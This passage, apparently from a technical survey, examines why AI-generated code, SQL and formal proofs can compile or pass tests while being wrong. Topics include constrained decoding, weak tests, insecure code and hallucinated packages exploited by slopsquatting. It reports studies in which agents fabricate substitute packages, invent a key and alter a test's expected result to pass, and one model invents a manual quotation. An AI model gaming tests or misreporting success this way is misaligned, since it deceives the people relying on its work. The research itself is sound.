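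A query with a wrong identifier can return nothing, which is easy to mistake for a sign that there are no problems. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory agent that had to report on quality problems at the bonding station and searched for "BOND-1", a station that didn't exist. The query returned no rows, so the agent concluded that there had been no failures and reported excellent quality. Across 72 calls with free-text arguments, the model made up 43% of the identifiers. If the tool had checked that the station existed before running the query, it could have returned an error. A fixed list of stations in the schema would also have ruled out "BOND-1", but unless the list included an option for "no match", the model would have had to pick a real station even when none matched.

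Placeholder dates are harder to notice because later calculations use them as real dates. Suppose the shop requires a purchase date, the customer doesn't give one, and the model writes 1 January 1970, a common default in software. On 5 December 2026, the refund program calculates that the order is 20,792 days old and rejects the refund as too late. If the other nine orders that day are ten days old, the average age in the shop's report is 2,088 days. If the model wrote null instead, the refund program could prompt the customer for the date, and the report could leave the order out of the average.

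## Type systems and the errors they leave

A JSON Schema gives every field of a record a type, and many programming languages do the same for a program's variables and functions. Before the program runs, a type checker tests whether it uses them in ways that match their types.

### What a type checker proves

Suppose a model writes code for the shop in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, and can call this function:

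```typescript
function refund(customerId: string, orderId: string, amount: number): boolean
```

The type checker keeps a list of the names the program has declared, with their types, and applies a fixed set of rules. One rule is that if *f* takes an argument of type *S* and returns type *T*, and the expression *e* has type *S*, then *f*(*e*) has type *T*. A call that passes "forty" as the amount breaks this rule. Another rule requires a function declared to return a number to do so on every path through its code.

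If a program passes type checking and the type system is sound, the program will never apply an operation to the wrong kind of value when it runs. TypeScript has some deliberate gaps, such as the type `any`, which turns off checking. Still, type checking covers every possible input, which a finite set of tests usually can't do.

Type checking covers only the types of values. The call `refund(orderId, customerId, amount)` passes even though its first two arguments are in the wrong order, because both are strings. A program meant to refund customers whose lamps arrived broken also passes if it refunds only those whose lamps arrived intact.

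### Enforcing types while the model writes

In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), Mündler, He and colleagues moved type checking into the sampling loop. They had found that about 6% of the compile errors in TypeScript code from six open-weight models were syntax errors. The other 94% were type errors, which an ordinary grammar can't block.

A normal type checker can't check code while a model is still writing it, because it needs a finished program. In one example, a model has written `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` turns text into a number, but `num` is already a number, so closing the parenthesis here would cause a type error. The model can still avoid the error by adding `.toString()` after `num`.

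| Next text | Allowed by the grammar | Allowed by the types | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | No | No | The bracket is still open |
| `ber` | Yes | No | The program has no variable called `number` |
| `()` | Yes | No | `num` is not a function |
| `, 10)` | Yes | No | The first argument must be text |
| `.toString()` | Yes | Yes | This turns `num` into text |

Without the type constraint, CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`.

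Mündler and colleagues use a prefix automaton to determine which partial programs can still become well-typed programs. Every state the automaton can reach has a path to a finished program. It reads the code one character at a time and records the declared names and the type that the current expression needs. If the expression has a different type, the automaton searches for a path to the needed type in a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. For example, if the code needs text and the expression is a number, reading the member `.toString` gives a function that returns text, and calling that function gives text, so the automaton allows `.toString()`.

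Types can nest without limit, so the search has to skip very complicated ones. The engine is therefore sound but incomplete, meaning it sometimes blocks a text that could still become a well-typed program.

Testing the whole vocabulary at each step exceeded a five-minute limit on every task, so the software instead draws one token, tests it, and draws again if it fails. With the smallest model, the first token drawn passed in 99.4% of cases. The median time per program rose by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP, two sets of short programming problems.

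On average across the six models, the number of programs that didn't compile fell by 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. Enforcing only the grammar, even perfectly, would have reduced it by just 9% and 5%. The share of programs that passed all the tests rose by about two percentage points on both sets.

In the published tables, 329 programs across both sets that had failed to compile now compiled. About 114 of them passed the tests, and the other 215 or so did the wrong thing. The share that passed depended heavily on the model. It was 15 of 21 for Qwen2.5 32B, but only about 15 of 99 for Gemma 2 2B.

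In one example, a model wrote a loop to find a number's largest divisor but included no return value for the case where the loop finds nothing. The engine forced the model to continue, and it added `return 1`. The type checker would also have accepted `return 7`, so the right answer came from the model.

### A replication with the opposite result

In June 2026, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same engine and found that it made results worse. They explain this with three sets of programs, which they call languages:

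- The model language contains the programs that the model writes with more than a negligible probability.
- The constrained language contains the programs that the engine allows.
- The target language contains the programs that the TypeScript compiler accepts.

In these terms, a sound engine's constrained language lies inside the target language, and a complete engine's contains all of it. The damage comes from programs that the model would write and the compiler would accept, but the engine blocks. (The target language is still much larger than the intended set, since it includes every program that compiles.)

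Biagiola and colleagues used the same six models at three temperatures, with ten runs for each of the 159 HumanEval problems. They also ran the weakest and strongest models on 390 MBPP problems, bringing the total to about 104,000 programs. Each program could take up to 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens. Each pair in the table gives the percentage without the type constraint, then the percentage with it.

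| Model and problem set | Passed tests, temperature 0.1 | Passed tests, 0.5 | Passed tests, 1.0 | Compiled, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 35.7 / 32.0 | 33.6 / 31.8 | 28.5 / 26.6 | 91.8 / 90.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 50.4 / 44.9 | 49.1 / 43.1 | 43.3 / 38.7 | 87.1 / 86.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, HumanEval | 58.4 / 50.5 | 59.2 / 52.2 | 59.2 / 53.0 | 92.6 / 92.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B, HumanEval | 70.4 / 67.6 | 71.2 / 67.7 | 70.4 / 68.4 | 98.3 / 94.6 |
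| Qwen2.5 32B, HumanEval | 82.3 / 72.3 | 81.9 / 75.1 | 81.5 / 74.7 | 98.1 / 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MBPP | 79.5 / 70.1 | 79.1 / 73.8 | 78.5 / 72.2 | 96.4 / 87.5 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B, HumanEval | 74.8 / 68.0 | 75.5 / 68.5 | 71.2 / 61.8 | 98.3 / 95.6 |
| CodeLlama 34B, HumanEval | 50.3 / 46.5 | 49.9 / 45.0 | 40.8 / 39.4 | 92.6 / 94.9 |

Functional correctness, the share of programs that passed all the tests, was 1.4 to 10 points higher without the constraint in all 24 settings. The difference was statistically significant in all but two, both at a temperature of 1.0. According to the paper's summary, the constraint improved the share of programs that compiled, but its table shows a lower share in 15 of the 24 settings. The main reason is that between 2% and 12% of the constrained programs reached the time or token limit, while almost none of the unconstrained ones did.

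Those failures are easy to notice, but silent errors also increased. The share of programs that compiled but failed the tests, found by subtracting those that passed from those that compiled, was higher with the constraint in 23 of the 24 settings, by about 4.6 percentage points on average. A few of these programs may be unfinished ones that happened to compile.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they used the engine differently. Mündler and colleagues wanted to imitate an engine that supports all of TypeScript, so they kept every unconstrained program that compiled and used the engine only for the rest. The engine therefore could not break a working program. Biagiola and colleagues used the engine for every program from the start. A developer can copy the first design by letting the model write freely, running the compiler, and turning on the engine only after a failure.

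### How a blocked name changes a program

One HumanEval problem is to count the even and odd palindromes (numbers that read the same backward) from 1 to *n* separately. Without the engine, Gemma 2 2B solved it with a loop that called `isPalindrome`, a function it defined further down. TypeScript allows this, but the engine doesn't support using a function before its definition.

With the engine on, the model wrote `is`, and the engine blocked the rest of the name. The model then wrote `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is "not a number". Later it started a helper function called `isN`, but the program never calls it.

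`isPalindrome` and `isNaN` both take a number and return true or false, so a type checker accepts either in place of the other. But `isNaN` is false for every number from 1 to *n*, so if the rest of the loop stayed the same, the program reports zero even and zero odd palindromes for any *n*. For *n* = 3, the correct answer is one even and two odd.

The engine blocks many working programs in this way. It would have rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without it. In some runs, the model didn't find a substitute for the blocked name and repeated the same text until it hit the limit.

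Biagiola and colleagues also tried training two models to write programs that the engine allows. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, this raised functional correctness with the engine from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% that the trained model reached without it. For Gemma 2 2B, the gap nearly disappeared, but mostly because the score without the engine fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. The share of Gemma's programs written without the engine that compiled rose from 91.8% to 97.9% even as fewer of them worked, because the training had rewarded the model only for satisfying the engine.

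### A complete grammar and four incomplete ones

TypeScript is too complicated for a complete engine, so Biagiola and colleagues switched to TOML, a simple configuration file format with lines such as `port = 8080`. They built a grammar that allows every valid TOML file, then made four incomplete versions, each missing one feature. None of the removed features is needed to express the data. The table shows the percentage of outputs that exactly matched the reference answer on 100 tasks, with ten runs each.

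| Model | No constraint | Complete grammar | No comments | No dotted keys | No optional spaces | No space before `=` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 31.3 | 48.1 | 48.1 | 48.8 | 33.9 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 40.3 | 41.3 | 41.3 | 41.3 | 29.2 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 63.0 | 15.7 | 1.9 |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model a lot but didn't help the largest, because the largest almost never made syntax errors. For Gemma, it raised the share of outputs that parsed from 58.9% to 87.2%. Exact matches rose by 16.8 points, and outputs that parsed but didn't match rose by 11.5 points.

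Forbidding a single optional space that the largest model normally writes caused 97% of its outputs to run into the time or token limit. A developer would notice this immediately. The result for Qwen2.5 32B is more worrying because it is harder to notice. With all optional spaces forbidden, its outputs parsed about as often as with no constraint (91% versus 90%), but exact matches fell from 40.3% to 29.2%.

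Biagiola and colleagues recommend that developers who can't have an engine that is both sound and complete choose a sound one, because its output comes with a guarantee. But their own results seem to favor completeness. The complete TOML grammar is unsound, since it allows a file to define the same key twice, yet it never made results worse. An ordinary parser or compiler can catch the errors an unsound engine lets through, but no later check can recover a correct program that an incomplete engine blocked.

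### Types for identifiers, units and limits

Richer types can help a compiler reject more incorrect programs. The shop could define `CustomerId` and `OrderId` as separate types instead of using strings for both, and the call with the swapped arguments would no longer compile. It could do the same for `Euros` and `Cents`. F# has built-in units of measure, so its compiler rejects a program that adds metres to seconds.

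These types can't distinguish C-10428 from C-10482, because both are customer numbers. They also depend on each plain value being given the right type at the start. If the model reads "4000" from a table in cents and writes `Euros(4000)`, the type checker accepts the mistake, and the rest of the program treats 40 euros as 4000.

A refinement type adds a condition to an ordinary type. The refund amount could have the type

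$$\{\, a : \text{number} \mid 0 < a \le \text{order.total} \,\}$$

and the type checker, usually with the help of an automated solver, would have to prove that the condition holds wherever the program calls `refund`. For the €40 lamp, this leaves 4,000 of the 50,000 amounts that the shop's schema allowed. Another condition could require the order to belong to the customer who is logged in, which would have stopped the refund to a stranger.

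Someone has to think of each condition and write it using data the program has. If the customer has bought two lamps for €40 each, the types above allow a refund for either one. They also allow a refund of €4, since some refunds are partial. Her message is the only record of which lamp broke and how much she wants back.

### Rules about what the program does

ChopChop, a framework by Nagy and colleagues, lets developers write such rules for constrained decoding. A developer supplies a grammar and a function called a pruner, which takes the set of all programs the model could still write and removes those that break the rule. If a token would leave no programs in the set, the engine blocks it.

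In one test, three small models rewrote ten short programs at five temperatures. When the engine enforced equivalence to the original program, 124 of the 150 attempts produced an equivalent program, compared with 39 when it enforced only the grammar and 26 with no constraint.

Some outputs constrained only by the grammar were very far from the intended set. CodeLlama 7B wrote "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program using explicit variable", which the grammar accepted as a series of function calls. A check for equivalence catches this error and another, in which the model left out `start +` from the original program's `start + (end - start) * scale`.

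However, this rule needs a correct program to start from, so it suits rewriting existing code more than writing new code. It also proves equivalence only through a fixed list of rewriting steps. The researchers manually checked 600 outputs from runs without the rule and found eight that a person could consider equivalent but that these steps could not prove equivalent.

*AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) targets three errors in C: using a pointer that may be null, dividing by something that may be zero, and reading a variable before it has a value. Its engine translates the unfinished program into logical formulas and uses a solver to check whether the program can still be completed safely. In one program, an early line stopped execution if the list `arr` was missing. When the researchers deleted that line, the engine blocked a later attempt to read from `arr`.

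Between 22% and 25% of the solver's queries timed out after five seconds. When that happened, the engine accepted the token unchecked, though a later check might still settle the question. The engine doesn't model the computer's memory, so it can't rule out that a program reads past the end of a list. The paper doesn't measure whether the programs did what the tasks asked, and a function that returns immediately without doing anything satisfies all three rules.

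Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) provide a stronger guarantee in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*. They had a model write new abilities for computer game characters while people were playing, and they prove that every script the model finishes will eventually stop and never cause a runtime error. To make this possible, they designed a restricted language without null values or recursion, and they stop every `while` loop after 100 iterations.

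The limit on loops can hide a failure that would otherwise be obvious, because a loop that needs 150 rounds ends after 100 without an error message. The proof also doesn't cover whether an ability does what its description says. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged that by scoring the scripts from 1 to 100. The constrained method produced usable scripts most often, but 33 of its 80 sets scored 90 or more, compared with 38 of the 80 that Claude wrote without a constraint. Claude is a stronger model than the constrained one, and it may have favoured its own work.

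*Projectional Decoding* (Chen, Hernández López and Babikian, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of how much such rules help. Models turned questions about a scene of objects into small programs that compute the answer. The rules covered types, the number of inputs to each operation, and circular references. The table shows the percentage of programs that obeyed all the rules, followed by the percentage that gave the right answer.

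| Model | No constraint | Grammar only | Grammar and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4 / 2 | 49 / 28 | 74 / 36 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60 / 39 | 61 / 37 | 80 / 40 |
| Qwen3 14B | 55 / 38 | 58 / 37 | 73 / 37 |

The smallest model improved a lot because it rarely wrote a valid program without the rules. With the rules, the other two wrote many more valid programs but hardly any more correct ones. For the 8B model, the share of programs that were valid but gave a wrong answer rose from about 22% to 40%.

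### Proofs of the wrong statement

Proof assistants have the richest type systems. In Lean, for example, a statement is a type and a proof is a program of that type, so Lean checks a proof by checking its type. A Lean statement can express almost any precisely defined property. If Lean accepts a proof of the statement, the statement is true given Lean's axioms.

But somebody still has to translate the original claim into Lean, and models increasingly do this too. Lean checks that the translation is well-formed, but it can't check that the translation means the same as the original, because the original is in ordinary language.

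*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of a calculus theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is bounded and includes its endpoints.) In a faithful translation, some point *x* in the set has a value at least as large as the value at every point *y* in the set. The translation also needs the condition that the set isn't empty. If a model omits this condition, the statement is false, so any attempt to prove it will fail and somebody may notice the error.

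If the model instead swaps the order of "some *x*" and "every *y*", the statement becomes "for every point *y*, there is a point *x* where the function's value is at least as large as at *y*". This is true of any function, since *x* can be *y* itself. Lean accepts the one-line proof, and the result looks just like a proof of the theorem.

*FaithformBench* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of translation error. Error induction turns a valid step into a false statement, and silent correction turns an invalid step into a true statement. Semantic drift is any other change in meaning, including the swapped order in the example. A proof search can sometimes expose the first two, if one already knows whether the original step was valid, but it does not detect drift.

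Silent correction matters most when the purpose is to find mistakes. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged that it had misrepresented about 2% of correct steps (18 of 1,038) but 19% of incorrect ones (22 of 117). One main cause was a loop that revised each translation until it compiled. When a student's mistake prevented the Lean statement from compiling, the loop corrected it, although the prompt told the model to keep the student's meaning even when it was wrong. Retries after a validation error padded short lists in much the same way.

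The other main cause was vagueness. When a student's step was ambiguous or trivial, the system sometimes wrote a stronger claim than the student had made.

A test set can also contain such mistakes. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) collects 227 statements from university textbooks and scores compilation separately from faithfulness. It flags 18 of them as either false in the textbook or missing context. A faithful translation of a false statement is also false, so a system that aims for provable statements would mistranslate it.

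Software verification has the same weakness. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer writes a specification next to the code, and the verifier tries to prove that the code meets it. As *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes, the code may pass because the specification is too weak to capture the intended behaviour. A specification for the shop might look like this:

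```dafny
method Refund(due: int) returns (paid: int)
  requires due > 0
  ensures paid <= due
```

The second line is the condition for calling the method, and the third is what the method guarantees. The author wanted to prevent the shop from paying too much, but a method that always pays nothing, or one that pays a negative amount, also meets this specification.

A specification can also be vacuous, meaning that it holds for a reason unrelated to the code. If a model writes `requires due > 0 && due < 0` for a method, no number meets the condition, so the verifier accepts any code in the method. Other Dafny code that calls the method will fail verification because it can't meet the condition. But Dafny can translate the method into Python, and an ordinary Python program can call it with any amount.

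## Code that compiles and runs but does the wrong thing

Most generated code has no formal specification like the one for `Refund`. A developer, or an agent working alone, usually accepts it if it compiles, runs and passes some tests. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) classifies many of the errors that pass these checks as functional bugs, where a program produces the wrong output or implements the wrong feature.

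### Code that hides its own failure

Suppose the shop asks a model for a function that converts refunds into euros for its accounts:

```python
def to_euros(amount, currency):
    try:
        rate = fetch_rate(currency)
    except Exception:
        rate = 1.0
    return amount * rate
```

The function gets the exchange rate from an outside service. If the request fails for any reason, the `except` line catches the error and the function continues with a rate of 1.0. Programmers call this swallowing an exception. While the service is down, a refund of £40 enters the accounts as €40, when at a rate of 1.15 it should be €46. A type checker accepts the code because 1.0 is a number, and a test passes as long as the service is running. Without the `try` and `except`, the program would stop with an error message, and somebody could enter the refund later.

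Code can sensibly continue after some errors. A shop's website can leave out product recommendations when the recommendation service fails, and nobody is misled. But if accounting code continues with an invented rate, that rate looks the same in the accounts as a real one.

*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) measured how common such code is with a scanner that looks for swallowed exceptions, success messages after a failure and similar patterns. The largest comparison covered 955 files attributed to AI agents and 955 written by people, matched by programming language and size. The scanner reported 0.435 severe findings per file in the AI code and 0.242 in the human code. The biggest gap was in exception handling, with 263 failures in the AI code and 185 in the human code. The human code did worse on unsupervised background tasks, and several other checks were about even, so the scanner doesn't flag AI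 code more often on every check.

The evidence is still fairly weak. Parris designed the scanner around habits noticed in AI-generated code, and acknowledges that a flagged line is not always a defect. The two groups of files may also contain different kinds of programs. Parris suggests that models learn to write code that hides failures because human raters penalise a crash more than a wrong result. This is plausible, but Parris has not tested it by comparing models before and after training on human ratings.

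Parris also had a language model inspect three files in which the scanner had reported 22 failed checks. The model marked 17 of those checks as passed. It may have overlooked failures, or the scanner may have raised false alarms.

Tests often don't run the code that handles errors. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined code changes submitted by agents and found that tests missed 81% of the new Python lines in blocks that catch errors. They missed most other new Python lines too, including 63% of assignments. The gap was wider in Java, at 86% against 16%, but there were only 43 error-handling lines.

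### Agents that invent what is missing

An agent can also keep a program running by inventing a package that it can't find. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, asked agents to set up Python projects that needed an unobtainable package, such as one on a server reachable only from inside a company's network. The agents should have reported that the setup was impossible. Since the tests could not legitimately pass, Matter counted every run that passed them as a fabrication.

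The agents usually wrote a small substitute package with the right name, so that the tests could import it. In a real project whose test needed a secret key, an agent invented a key, wrote a package that returned it, and then changed the test's expected result to match. The two published setup systems in the study, Repo2Run and SetupX, mostly still reported success. Repo2Run checks only that the tests can be found and loaded, not that they pass.

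With SetupX, a rule against writing substitutes reduced fabrication from 16 of 16 runs to 15 of 24. One agent mentioned the rule, failed to reach the server, and wrote the package anyway with the comment "This is the expected environment setup, not a test workaround."

Matter then built a simpler agent to compare countermeasures. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended in fabrication.

| Countermeasure | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
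|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| General policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy that also forbids substitute packages, and reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Direct rule against substitutes in the prompt | 3 | 0 |
| Direct rule and reporting tool, with a report ending the run | 0 | 0 |

The reporting tool is an escape value for agents, but neither model used it when it was provided on its own. Many of the models in Usman's tests likewise ignored `insufficient_evidence` when the schema allowed it. The rule had to name the forbidden behaviour, and Qwen also needed a way to stop. With only the direct rule, Qwen avoided fabrication in 13 runs but continued to the 60-step limit in all of them.

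Even with the strongest combination, 13 of 16 runs in Repo2Run initially ended in fabrication. Repo2Run's original prompt heavily emphasized passing the tests, and the number fell to zero after Matter replaced it. This was a student project with two models and two impossible setups, so the exact numbers may not generalize. Programmers also write stand-ins for packages during testing, but they know they have done so.

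Models without tools also write code for impossible requests. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 such requests, for example to count the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. The models wrote code with no basis in fact 54% of the time and refused 31% of the time. They almost never refused similar but possible requests.

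About 43% of the baseless answers contained code that would compile and run, with errors only in what the comments, names or explanation claimed. In one case, a user wanted to rely on a processor guarantee that doesn't exist. gpt-oss 120B invented a quotation from Intel's manual confirming it and wrote a data structure that relied on the guarantee.

### Tests that accept wrong code

Suppose the shop tests its refund function with an order for a single lamp. A function that always refunds the first item in an order would pass this test, but it would refund the wrong item whenever the broken one isn't first.

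Having too few tests inflates scores on coding benchmarks. In 2023, Jiawei Liu and colleagues published EvalPlus, which expanded the tests in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, about 80-fold. Many programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones.

Later benchmarks use larger tasks. In SWE-bench, a model receives a description of a real problem in a software project and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The patch counts as correct if it passes the project's existing tests and the tests the developers added with their own fix. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises two early audits. In one, 12.75% of 251 patches from a GPT-4 agent were wrong but passed. The other covered three systems on a subset called SWE-bench Verified, where on average 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong.

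*SWE-ABS* (2026) gives two reasons why a wrong patch can pass its tests. The tests may never run some of the code that the patch should change, or they may run it without checking the result that matters. *SWE-ABS* addresses the first problem by generating tests for the code the original tests missed. For the second, it generates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then adds tests that reject them.

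*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed, or about 20%, across the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. With 500 tasks per submission, this lowers the average score from about 74% to 59%. All 30 submissions changed rank, according to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), so the old tests had not inflated every score equally.

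Some of the rejected patches may have been correct, because a test can also be too narrow. Before the main evaluation, SWE-ABS found that its new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the developers' fixes. The researchers corrected or removed those tests, but similar ones may remain.

Tests written by people have this fault too. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models solved them inconsistently. The engineers found tests that required one particular implementation and tests for requirements missing from the problem description. In SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of 731 tasks, auditors revised 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. A test suite can therefore accept incorrect programs and reject correct ones, so a model's score can be too high or too low.

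### Working code with security holes

A program can do everything the user asked and still let an attacker in. Ordinary tests rarely detect this because they use inputs an honest user would send.

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured function and security on the same tasks. They started with 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one, and had agents write the missing code. They made three tasks from each vulnerability, 450 in total, ranging from a single function to a large part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

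The six agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Their code both worked and was secure for only 16.4% to 25.1% of them, with Claude Fable 5 the highest.

In one task, an agent had to rewrite a deleted source file whose code imported archives of YAML files (YAML is a text format for data). Kimi K3 used the default loader of a Java library, which lets a file specify which kinds of objects the program creates, so an attacker can make the program create objects it was never meant to handle. Kimi K3 compiled its code, wrote its own checks and fixed an error with corrupt archives. The result passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's safe loader and passed both sets of tests.

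The agents did best on memory safety, where an average of 34.3% of attempts both worked and were secure. The defence there is usually a local check, such as whether a position lies inside a list. The average was 2.4% for vulnerabilities that let an attacker make the server send requests to other machines, and 0.7% for those that reveal private information. To prevent these two kinds of vulnerability, a program needs a rule about which machines it may contact or which data it may show, and the instructions didn't state one.

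The share of secure code would probably be higher for ordinary programming, because all the tasks came from code in which developers had already introduced a vulnerability, and Wu and colleagues favoured complicated cases. They also didn't compare the models with human programmers given the same instructions. But familiar code may carry a particular risk: in a sample of failed attempts, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, along with its vulnerability.

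Wu and colleagues repeated the test with four agents after adding one sentence that asked for secure code. The table shows the percentage of tasks before and after.

| Model | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1 → 87.6 | 24.7 → 46.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 → 91.8 | 22.0 → 37.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1 → 87.6 | 21.3 → 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6 → 70.4 | 18.0 → 19.1 |

For three of the four, the reminder helped a lot and had almost no downside, so part of the problem was the lack of a reminder. Most of the code still failed one of the two sets of tests.

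Other benchmarks show a similar gap between working code and secure code. *BaxBench* (2025) had models write the server side of web applications. The best model, OpenAI's o1, produced correct programs 62% of the time, and the researchers could exploit about half of each model's correct programs. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) introduced SusVibes, a set of tasks from real projects, and found exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 70% of coding agents' working solutions.

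The security company Endor Labs runs newer agents on a benchmark based on SusVibes. Haynes (2026) reported in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* that, as of September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had produced working code for 87.2% of the tasks and code that was also secure for 37.4%. It ranked first, but about 57% of its working patches were still vulnerable. Endor Labs explains that the instructions tell agents to follow good security practice but don't reveal that the missing code is critical for security. Endor Labs has since re-evaluated some earlier scores that were too high because of scoring errors and cheating by agents.

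Haynes puts the cost of each secure patch at about $10. Reviewing the whole run by hand would cost roughly $7,800, because a reviewer has to read every patch to find the secure ones. Endor Labs has a commercial interest in this argument, but the reasoning is sound. If working and vulnerable patches look alike, review stays just as expensive even when generation gets cheaper.

Veracode, which sells security testing, publishes figures for more models. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reports that more than 95% of generated code had correct syntax, but only about 55% passed its security tests. In the summer edition, the *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored highest of 11 new models at 68%, and six scored between 50% and 53%. These percentages are not comparable with those for code that is both working and secure because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a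 program that does nothing passes every security test.

### Names of packages that do not exist

Programs rely on packages of code that other people have published. Python developers install most of them from a registry called PyPI, and JavaScript developers use npm. A model may tell a developer to install a package that neither registry has, which researchers call a package hallucination. At first, the installer reports that it can't find the package. Once an attacker has registered the name, as in MITRE's package example, the installation succeeds and brings in the attacker's code. Registering invented names for this purpose is called slopsquatting.

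In 2025, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured the problem in 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names. The researchers reran some of the prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back in all ten runs in 43% of cases and in none of them in 39%. The recurring names are the ones useful to an attacker, who can find them by asking a model ordinary programming questions.

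In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. In November, Churilov looked up the package names in the live registries. A name counted as invented only if two methods failed to find it on two separate days, or if somebody had registered it after the model wrote it. The table shows the percentage of package mentions that were invented.

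| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.0 | 2.7 | 5.0 |

The best commercial model of 2024 had a rate of 3.6%, so the best models have improved little since then. But DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, now does about as well as the closed ones. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of all answers contained at least one invented name. The five models don't include the strongest ones available in December 2026, and they had no access to the registries. An agent that searches a registry before it writes an install command should do better.

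These errors are hard to count accurately. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates about a quarter higher on average, mainly because they counted some correct import statements as errors. An import name can differ from the package name. For example, a Python program that uses the package PyYAML imports it under the name `yaml`.

All five models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registers one of them could reach users of several companies' models at once. More than half of the names differ by a single character from the name of a registered package.

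Models are much more likely to accept an invented name when it comes from the user. When Dasu and colleagues asked open-weight models for help with npm packages that had never existed, the models wrote code for them 94% of the time. When the name was a misspelling of a real Python or JavaScript package, or something similar, the models accepted it only 14% of the time. Size didn't help much, since models with at least 80 billion parameters still wrote code for 85% of the nonexistent npm and Rust packages. One model described an invented package for cleaning up user input as a Microsoft product, which would give a developer less reason to check whether it existed.

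### When the name exists

Attackers have registered at least one of these names. Of the 2,282 names that matched no existing package when Churilov's models wrote them, 25 had been registered about six months later. One had carried malware, which npm removed. Another was a declared name reservation, and a third was empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, so they may include attacks, harmless projects and names that researchers registered to protect others.

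Churilov had also accidentally published the list of shared names. One of the 104 published names was registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 others, so the leak had no visible effect. However, the comparison could only have detected a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

The models also recommended at least 23 names of malicious packages that the registries had already removed.

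Registries have some defences. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names and treats certain spellings as the same name. npm lets organisations reserve a prefix for their packages, and it replaces some malicious packages with empty placeholders. But neither registry reviews a new publisher's first upload. When Churilov reported an earlier list of shared names, PyPI's security team replied that anyone could still register 41 of them.

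Once an attacker has registered the name, the usual automatic checks no longer help. The installer downloads whatever the registry has under that name. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, confirms that the download matches what the publisher uploaded, but the publisher is the attacker. If the package contains functions with the expected names and types, the program also compiles and passes its tests.

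Spracklen and other researchers have proposed training models to stop inventing package names, using the registry to check which names are real. They note that if an attacker registers an invented name first, the training would treat it as valid.

A model can recommend a real package that does the wrong job, even when no attacker is involved. One model in Dasu and colleagues' test recommended `pywfm` for reading oscilloscope files. PyPI has a package with that name, but it is a machine-learning tool from 2015. The install command succeeds, so the developer finds out only when the program tries to use functions that the package doesn't have.

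Dasu and colleagues also found answers in which the model wrote ordinary code with real packages and attached the invented name to it. Of the baseless answers about nonexistent packages and features, 18% would still compile and run, including these. A registry check would not flag this code, because everything it installs is real.

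## Database queries that run and return the wrong answer

A database query can also use only tables and columns that exist and still return the wrong answer. Companies keep their orders, customers and payments in tables, which analysts query in SQL. Text-to-SQL systems let people ask questions in ordinary language instead. The model receives the question and a list of the tables and columns, then writes a query that the database runs.

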